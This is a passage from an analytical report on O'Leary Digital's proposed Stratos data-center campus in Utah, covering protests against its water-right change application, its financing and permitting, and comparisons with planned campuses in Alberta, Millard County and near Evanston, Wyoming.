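Its lawyers object that the change would turn a seasonal water right for farming into a continuous industrial supply. Utah does not let a user enlarge a water right by changing its purpose, and a longer season of use can enlarge the right even if the annual volume stays the same.

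Farmers in northern Utah usually irrigate from about April to October. In winter, the stream flows past the ranch to wetlands, other users or the lake. A campus that drew its water evenly all year would divert about 510 acre-feet from November through March, when the ranch now takes none, and deplete about 410 of them. In summer, the campus would take less than the ranch, so more water might flow downstream, though more of it would evaporate on the way than in winter.

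This could harm someone with a winter water right or a wetland that depends on winter flow, even if the annual total improved. A power plant is also less flexible than a ranch in a drought. A rancher can leave a field dry for a year, but a data center's tenants expect it to run every day, so the company would have a strong incentive to use its full supply even when the stream was low.

O'Leary Digital's main answer is that "no new water will be consumed". Palandjian said the company had capped its use below what the land consumes today, and he asked the state to judge it by the same standard as every other water user. That addresses the objection to the annual volume but not the one to the season of use, which the company could answer by storing summer water for the winter or by accepting monthly limits.

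### The canal company and the wildlife division

The Bear River Canal Company, which holds major water rights on tributaries of the lake, has a less direct stake. Its attorney argued that new depletions would worsen the lake's low levels and reduce the "quantity, quality, and availability of water in the Basin", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). The wording closely follows H.B. 60, which suggests the attorney wrote the objection with the new public welfare test in mind.

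Salt Wells Spring Stream does not supply the Bear River, so taking water from it would not empty the company's canals. The company may be worried that a lower lake would lead the state to restrict older users elsewhere in the basin. Its objection also depends on an increase in depletion, which O'Leary Digital denies. If the ranch turns out to consume more than 987 acre-feet, the objection is much weaker.

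The protest from the Utah Division of Wildlife Resources is more awkward for the developer because the division belongs to the same department as Wilhelmsen's office and holds water rights in the area. Its director, Riley Peck, wrote that the application appeared to enlarge both the water right and the area where the owner could use it. He warned that this, combined with extreme drought, could further harm the division's water rights, wildlife and public recreation.

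H.B. 60 weakens the recreation argument, but impairment of existing rights is still a direct reason to refuse or limit a change. The company answers Peck as it answers the canal company, but also cites the pipeline and public metering. A larger place of use is not harmful in itself if a cap limits the volume, but the company would still have to show that its new schedule and return point leave the division's water intact.

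The division manages the waterfowl area at Locomotive Springs, where a shortage of water has already hindered habitat restoration. FRIENDS says the ranch's diversion point is about two miles from the springs. It noted that Wilhelmsen had rejected applications for new groundwater in the region, including one for a source about 15 miles from the springs. In her order rejecting that application, she found that heavy pumping in nearby Curlew Valley had substantially reduced the springs' flow.

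The comparison has limits, because pumping lowers the water table, while diverting a stream takes water that has already reached the surface. O'Leary Digital is also asking to change an old right, whereas the rejected applicants wanted new ones. But FRIENDS says the company has not evaluated the effect on the springs, and it is reasonable to demand an evaluation when the diversion is so close to them.

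### How the lake's decline affects the decision

The Great Salt Lake fell to a record low in November 2022. It became saltier, populations of brine shrimp and brine flies crashed, and more dust blew off the exposed lakebed. Many of the 10 to 12 million birds that visit each year eat the shrimp and flies. In his protest, Scott Lake put the lake's contribution to the local economy at $1.3 billion a year and argued that a new industrial user would undermine more than $250 million of state investment in water metering and at least $300 million for farm conservation.

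That November, Governor Cox suspended new appropriations of water in the lake's basin. The order does not prevent the sale of an existing right, so it does not settle this case. FRIENDS also complains that Wilhelmsen's office has interpreted the suspension as excluding tributaries of the north arm, into which Hansel Valley drains. In May, Cox promised that "in no event will the developer reduce water going to the Great Salt Lake", according to KSL's *New Utah law raises concerns for those who oppose Box Elder County*. He also asked the developer for a public water plan that would show this to state officials.

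The project by itself would barely change the lake's level. Its 987 acre-feet, spread over a lake of about 600,000 acres, would be one-fiftieth of an inch deep, and the ranch already consumes some of that water. Palandjian compared the campus's water use to that of a golf course in southern Utah. It is probably closer to that of two courses, but his point about scale is fair. The concern is that hundreds of small depletions caused the lake's decline, and that Utah will never reverse the decline if it approves each depletion because it is small.

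H.B. 60 makes that argument difficult to win. Wilhelmsen may not reject an application on public welfare grounds if its effect on water would be "negligible", and the company's lawyers can use the same arithmetic to argue that the effect on the whole lake meets that standard. Opponents have a better chance if they focus on nearby springs, wetlands and water rights, where a few hundred acre-feet could matter. Wilhelmsen has acknowledged that the lake can be a factor, but she has not said how she would measure the project's effect on it.

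### Whether the company can pay for the project

O'Leary Digital says it has raised $20 million and is seeking another $30 million. It also has purchase agreements for about 11,000 acres. Whether $50 million is enough depends on what Wilhelmsen counts as the "proposed works". That sum might pay for a diversion, a treatment system and a 2.5-mile pipeline, but it is about 0.1% of the $45 billion or more that a 3 GW first phase might cost, excluding chips.

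Scott Lake argued in May that an applicant must be able to pay for the development the water would serve, and that this developer had no tenant or financing. He also considered the application speculative. In April, O'Leary had told CBC News that getting a permit for his Alberta campus would trigger its financing, engineering and design. The October application addresses part of Lake's criticism with an engineering report and some money, but it does not address the lack of a tenant.

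The company can reasonably respond that no lender would finance a campus without water. Hardly any large project could get a water right if the State Engineer required developers to have all the money first, but if she required almost none, they could tie up water for projects they might never build. She could reduce that risk by approving only enough water for the first phase, since the law allows her to approve a change for part of the water.

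### The hearing, the decision and the courts

Opponents had filed more than 900 formal protests by the December 1 deadline, fewer than in the spring, although thousands of people signed on to them. Some protesters pasted in text from activism apps and forgot to delete the instructions, while law firms and environmental coalitions sent detailed objections. Wilhelmsen may consider a protest only where it addresses one of the conditions for approval, so the number of protests does not matter legally.

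She told FOX 13 on December 2 that she would probably hold a hearing to take testimony and ask questions. A decision can take up to 18 months. Eighteen months from the filing would be April 2028, several months before the air permit is likely. She could approve the change, reject it, or approve it with limits on volume, season and reporting.

Either side could then ask a court to review the decision, but H.B. 60 has made this harder for ordinary opponents. Anyone can pay $15 to protest, but only a person who has suffered or will suffer a "particularized injury" from the decision can appeal it. A neighbor whose spring might fail would probably qualify, as would O'Leary Digital if Wilhelmsen refused its application, but someone in Salt Lake City worried about the lake in general might not. Whoever appeals must also mail a notice to everyone who filed a protest, which means more than 900 letters.

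## Three comparable campuses in Alberta, Utah and Wyoming

O'Leary Digital might not build its Utah campus even if it has a water right. Similar announced campuses with their own gas plants provide a useful check on its schedule, costs and job numbers. The closest are the company's own Wonder Valley Alberta, Joule Capital Partners' campus in Millard County, Utah, and Prometheus Hyperscale's campus near Evanston, Wyoming. None of them appears to be operating.

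### Wonder Valley Alberta

O'Leary announced the Alberta campus in December 2024, 14 months before the Utah joint venture. The site is in the Greenview Industrial Gateway, an industrial district near Grande Prairie in northwestern Alberta. The original plan began with 1.4 GW of gas-fired power and grew to 7.5 GW, the same scale as the Utah project, as Reevely (2026) noted in *Utah’s Box Elder County approves Kevin O’Leary’s other Wonder Valley data centre*. The gas plant could be as large as 8.5 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *Kevin O' Leary Backs Large-Scale Data Centre Projects in US, Canada*.

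The usual cost estimate for Wonder Valley in Alberta is $70 billion in Canadian dollars, or about US$50 billion. Press reports often leave out the currency, which makes the campus look about 40 percent more expensive to American readers. The technology blogger Heer (2026), in *Alberta’s ‘Wonder Valley’ Is Still Just a Thought*, called the price "madness" because it would pay for five data centers like the one Meta is building near Edmonton. Meta's data center is much smaller, with a capacity of one gigawatt and a cost of more than $13 billion, according to Krugel (2026) in *Meta to build $13B data centre north of Edmonton*. Wonder Valley's estimate is about $9.3 billion per gigawatt, which is less than Meta's.

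If anything, the estimate looks low, since a 7.5 GW campus would cost nearly $100 billion at Meta's price per gigawatt. The comparison is rough because Meta's gigawatt is for a data center, while O'Leary Digital's 7.5 GW is for a power plant, part of which would be kept in reserve.

In February 2026 O'Leary Digital said that permitting for the Alberta campus was "underway". Eight months later Greenview's planning department told The Verge, as quoted by Heer, that it had received no permit applications. The company's statement may still have been true, because it could have been preparing studies or talking to provincial regulators, who must also approve a large power plant. The campus still had no publicly announced tenant, and the most recent progress Heer could find was that the site had been redesignated for industrial use.

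The company also said in February that it had begun engaging with Indigenous communities whose traditional lands include the industrial district. It did not name them or say that any supported the project. In January 2025 Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation had published an open letter to Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, objecting that the government had not consulted the nation. It is unclear whether later talks changed the nation's position.

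Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could affect their rights, and a court can set aside a permit if the consultation was inadequate. A developer's meetings can help meet that duty, but the government remains responsible for it. The ranchers around Hansel Valley have no comparable right to be consulted.

Alberta also taxes data centers differently. The Government of Alberta's *AI Data Centres in Alberta* promises no subsidies and describes a levy of up to 2 percent on the value of large data centers' computing equipment, or up to $20 million on $1 billion of equipment. In Utah, a tenant would pay $12 million on the same equipment and get all of it back. The tax terms would favor Utah for an O'Leary Digital tenant that could use either campus.

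### Joule's campus in Millard County

Joule Capital Partners plans a 4,000-acre data center campus in rural western Utah, southwest of Salt Lake City. In August 2025 it announced an agreement with the engine maker Caterpillar and a local dealer for 4 GW of power. Creekstone Energy is planning a campus near Delta, in the same county, that could reach 10 GW. Harkins (2026) reported in *Developers of the ‘largest data center campus in the world’ in Utah* that Creekstone had enlisted the University of Utah to check its claim that new technology would produce far more water than the campus consumed.

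Joule has asked for air permits for six gas plants with 69 Caterpillar generators each, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Company seeks permits for six gas power plants to run data center* (2026), a news brief from an environmental group. The model named in the 2025 announcement produces about 2.5 MW, so the 414 generators would have a combined capacity of just over 1 GW, about a quarter of the 4 GW Joule announced.

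The six plants could emit up to 5.2 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about 9 percent of Utah's carbon dioxide emissions in 2023, and more than 4,100 tons of pollutants that form smog and soot. If Stratos used similar engines for its 1.5 GW first phase, it would emit about 7.5 million tons of greenhouse gases and 5,900 tons of the other pollutants at the same rates. At 7.5 GW, the greenhouse gas total would be about a fifth higher than with 42 percent efficient engines. Actual emissions should be lower than these upper limits.

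Joule's greenhouse gas figure matches Utah Clean Energy's engine estimate for Stratos so closely that the group probably based its estimate on Joule's application. If so, each of Joule's six plants would emit about 230 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, slightly below the usual 250-ton threshold for a major source. Joule may have divided the project for reasons other than staying under the threshold, such as building in stages. Regulators also generally count neighboring plants under common control as one source. Dividing the Stratos plant into 500 MW blocks would not bring it under the threshold, because each block of such engines would emit around 670 tons.

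Joule's construction progress is harder to establish. In August 2026, Oil & Gas Watch described the power plant sites as farm fields, which suggests that little work had been done on them. It is unclear whether Joule has a tenant or has raised the money to build.

### Prometheus Hyperscale near Evanston

Prometheus began in 2020 as a plan for a 120 MW data center and relaunched in 2024 as a much larger project, according to *Wyoming Approves Prometheus Hyperscale's Gigawatt Data Center Campus* (Oladimeji, 2026). Its founder, Trenton Thornock, wants to build on his family's ranch, about 12 miles east of Evanston and close to the Utah border. The project had a county permit by September 2021, when Thornock asked to move the site because an engineer had found poor ground for the foundations, according to the Uinta County Herald's *Uinta County Commission meeting*.

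The current plan is for 1.25 GW on 506 acres, with room to grow to 5 GW. Prometheus Hyperscale (2026) says the campus would generate all its own electricity with gas engines and turbines. Hedreen (2025), of S&P Global, reported that PureWest Energy had agreed to supply gas and that Frontier Carbon Solutions would store carbon dioxide to offset the plant's emissions.

Frontier would bring the carbon dioxide from ethanol plants in the Midwest, not from the Evanston plant, and inject it underground about 60 miles from the campus, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Can an AI data center be ‘green'?* (2025). Amory Lovins, who founded the clean energy nonprofit Rocky Mountain Institute, called this "a pretty sketchy model" and said it would be more straightforward to make clean power on site. Thornock answered that outsiders could certify and audit the storage. Even if the storage works as promised,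 it would not reduce nitrogen oxides near the plant.

Thornock said he had asked for no tax abatements and would raise the money from private investors through a bond offering managed by Morgan Stanley, Jean reported in *Uinta County OKs Huge Data Center* (2026). She describes the proceeds as equity, but bonds are normally debt, so it is unclear how much of the risk the owners would take. In June the county commissioners approved letters of support addressed to executives at Meta and Microsoft, TownLift reported in *Proposed AI data center near Evanston advances as Prometheus courts major tech* (2026). Prometheus hoped to attract both companies, but neither had publicly agreed to rent the campus.

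### The Wyoming permit and the court case

Uinta County's planning commission unanimously recommended the project on May 27. Residents filled the room and the hallway, but only a handful spoke, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Uinta County Planners Give Unanimous OK To 1.25-Gigawatt Prometheus Data Center* (2026). The county commissioners unanimously approved a conditional use permit on June 16 after hearing comments that were about evenly divided.

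The permit has 15 conditions, WyoFile reported. Prometheus must begin construction within five years, repair two county roads and pay for emergency services during construction. It must publish its water use every year for ten years. Within 90 days of opening, it must complete an analysis of how the campus's heat disperses. The county will inspect the project annually and may suspend or revoke the permit for a material violation.

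These conditions address some of the complaints about Stratos, but their terms are not always better. The heat analysis would come after the campus opened, too late to affect the choice of site. The noise limit at the boundary is 60 decibels, looser than Box Elder County's limits of 55 by day and 45 at night. But Uinta County kept the power to revoke its permit, whereas Utah law makes Box Elder County's consent irrevocable.

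Opposition in Uinta County was much smaller. Alex Rossi, an Evanston resident, had collected 86 signatures online and 55 on paper by the time the commissioners voted. The group's petition, *NO Data Center in Uinta County WY Without Representation* (2026), asked the county to withhold approval and public money until Prometheus met a list of conditions. Rossi told Jean he feared that residents would be left "holding the bag", as they had been when Evanston spent $4.8 million renovating a building partly for a brewery that never opened there.

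On July 16 three residents asked a state court to review the permit. They accused officials and the developer of holding private meetings and two commissioners of nepotism, and objected that nobody had studied the environmental effects of the cooling system. The county denied wrongdoing and filed a motion to dismiss on July 24. One petitioner withdrew, and the others missed the 15-day deadline to respond. Judge James Kaste dismissed the case on August 17 because the petitioners had missed the deadline and had not shown any harm "different from any other person in Uinta County", WyoFile reported.

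Prometheus's president, Trevor Neilson, told Jean that the court had agreed the appeal was frivolous. WyoFile's account of the ruling doesn't support that, because Kaste never decided whether the meetings were improper or the studies inadequate. The ruling is also a poor guide to BEAR's lawsuit in Utah, because BEAR has lawyers and has filed its arguments, and its case is mainly about whether voters have a constitutional right to a referendum.

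The ruling is more relevant to the Utah water application because H.B. 60 requires a "particularized injury" for an appeal, which is much like the harm the Wyoming petitioners failed to show.

By late August Prometheus had not begun construction in Uinta County and was preparing for a county meeting on its power plant, according to *Prometheus Pushes Ahead On $32B Wyoming Data Centers As Legal Challenge Fades* (Jean, 2026). The $32 billion in the headline included $16 billion for a second campus near Casper, in Natrona County. Thornock said in September that the tenant for the Casper campus would not commit until it had "a clear line of sight" to the permits, according to *Natrona County Residents Pack Meeting To Hear Plans For Huge 1.25-GW Data* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026).

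On October 21, Bleizeffer (2026) reported in *Natrona County and Prometheus Hyperscale consider bypassing state review* that the company and the county were considering an "industrial park exemption" from state review, which watchdog groups feared would weaken regulation. A week later, Prometheus canceled the Casper campus but said it was still pursuing the one near Evanston (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Prometheus cancels data center proposal near Casper*). The cancellation removed half of the $32 billion before any construction had begun.

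### The four projects compared

The date in each entry is that of the latest clear information.

| | Wonder Valley Utah | Wonder Valley Alberta | Joule, Millard County | Prometheus, Evanston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity | 7.5 GW (Oct. 2026) | 7.5 GW (Feb. 2026) | 4 GW (Aug. 2025) | 1.25 GW, with room for 5 GW (June 2026) |
| First phase | 1.5 GW (Oct. 2026) | 1.4 GW (Dec. 2024) | About 1 GW in permit applications (Aug. 2026) | 1.25 GW, built in stages (June 2026) |
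| Power source | Gas, equipment not chosen (Oct. 2026) | Mainly gas (Dec. 2024) | Gas engines (Aug. 2026) | Gas engines and turbines (June 2026) |
| Permits | Project area approved (May 2026); no water right or air permit (Dec. 2026) | No applications to Greenview planners (Oct. 2026) | Air permits requested (Aug. 2026) | County use permit (June 2026); status of state permits unclear |
| Named tenant | None (Dec. 2026) | None (Oct. 2026) | Unclear | None; letters sent to Meta and Microsoft (June 2026) |
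| Financing | $20 million raised, $30 million sought (Oct. 2026) | Money for permitting, amount undisclosed (Feb. 2026) | Unclear | Private investors and a bond offering planned (June 2026) |
| Construction | Not begun (Dec. 2026) | No sign of a start (Oct. 2026) | Plant sites still farm fields (Aug. 2026) | Not begun (Aug. 2026) |
| Opposition | Three lawsuits (Oct. 2026); over 900 water protests (Dec. 2026) | Objection from Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation (Jan. 2025) | Unclear | 141 petition signatures (June 2026); court case dismissed (Aug. 2026) |

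### Which comparisons are fair

Wonder Valley Alberta is the best guide to how O'Leary Digital works. It has the same developer and planned capacity as the Utah project, and neither has a tenant. Alberta had a 14-month head start, but Utah has gone further in some respects, with an approved project area, tax terms and a detailed water application. Much of that speed came from MIDA's ability to offer land-use rules and tax terms together. Greenview's planners had no applications to consider, so the comparison doesn't show that Alberta's regulators are slow.

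Joule is the most useful comparison for air pollution because Utah regulators will review both plants. They may have to decide what controls to require on Joule's hundreds of gas engines before O'Leary Digital applies for a permit. That decision would not determine the outcome of the Stratos application, because local weather and existing air quality differ between the two sites and O'Leary Digital may still choose turbines instead of engines.

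Prometheus plans a first phase almost as large as Stratos's, and its figures raise doubts about some of O'Leary Digital's. Prometheus expects to take 48 to 60 months to build 1.25 GW, or about 0.25 to 0.31 GW a year. If O'Leary Digital gets its air permit in late 2028, it would have to build about 1.2 GW a year to reach 3 GW by April 2031, which is four to five times as fast. At Prometheus's pace, the whole 7.5 GW would take 24 to 30 years. O'Leary Digital might build much faster by working on several blocks at once, but it would need far more money and equipment.

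The job projections also differ. Jean reported that Prometheus expected about 200 permanent jobs at 1.25 GW, or 160 per gigawatt. At that rate, a 7.5 GW campus would have 1,200 permanent jobs, well below the 2,000 projected for Box Elder County residents and the 4,850 employees in the water application. Advanced manufacturing on the same land could explain some of the difference.

Prometheus's water estimate is also far lower. The company expects to use as much water as 15 homes and says it will not draw from the nearby Bear River, according to Thomas (2026), in *1.25GW data center approved on ranchland near Evanston, Wyoming*. Fifteen homes probably use 5 to 8 acre-feet a year, which would scale to 30 to 48 acre-feet at 7.5 GW. That is close to the 24 that O'Leary Digital's representatives first gave for Stratos and far below the 987 in its October filing. Either Prometheus has a more water-efficient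 design or it has not yet counted all its water use. The increase in the Stratos estimate is a reason to suspect the second.

Comparisons of tax revenue are the least reliable, because the Wyoming figure is a projection for a state and the Utah figure is a guaranteed minimum for a county. Prometheus cites a University of Wyoming projection of $53 million a year in state taxes from its 1.25 GW campus. MIDA agreed to guarantee Box Elder County at least $30 million a year from the first phase of Stratos, which was planned at 3 GW in April and has since shrunk to 1.5 GW.

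The levels of opposition are also hard to compare. Stratos would cover far more land and drain toward a lake that Utah residents already worry about. Box Elder County's closed vote and the size of the tax rebates added to the anger. Uinta County has far fewer people than Box Elder County, so 141 signatures there represent a larger share of residents than they would in Box Elder, though still well under 1 percent.

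### Announced and built capacity

At full size, the four campuses in the table would have 24 GW of capacity. Their first phases add up to about 5 GW, which for Joule includes only the capacity in its permit applications. None of that 5 GW appears to be generating power. For these projects, the first phase is a much better guide to what developers are trying to build than the total in the press release.

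On December 5, 2026, Cleanview's *Data Centers in Utah* listed 14 operating campuses statewide, 3 under construction and 21 planned. These counts probably understate the gap between planned and operating capacity, because several planned campuses are far larger than any now operating in the state.

O'Leary has said that half of the data centers announced over the previous three years "will never get built", according to IBTimes UK. He described his job as preparing "shovel-ready permits", not necessarily building the data center. This helps explain why he can announce two 7.5 GW campuses with so little money. If a hyperscaler bought a permitted site from him, the project could succeed for its investors before it produced any electricity.

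None of this proves that the projects will fail. Large power plants take years to permit, and Wonder Valley Alberta is only two years old. Prometheus is more worrying because it has been planning since 2020, and its planned size has grown tenfold without construction starting. Meta's Alberta project moved much faster. Meta announced it in July 2026, and the provincial government already describes it as under construction. Meta knew it would use the data center itself, so it could wait until its plans were ready to announce it, whereas O'Leary Digital and Prometheus have to publicize their sites early to find a customer.

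In the Verge article that Heer quotes, Paul Palandjian of O'Leary Digital called the search for a tenant and financing a "chicken-and-egg problem". He said hyperscalers now expect a developer to show how their first data centers could be running by mid-2028. The Utah campus will probably miss that date because its air permit is unlikely before late 2028. The proposed federal rule on early construction could save time on the buildings, but O'Leary Digital would still need the permit to run the engines.
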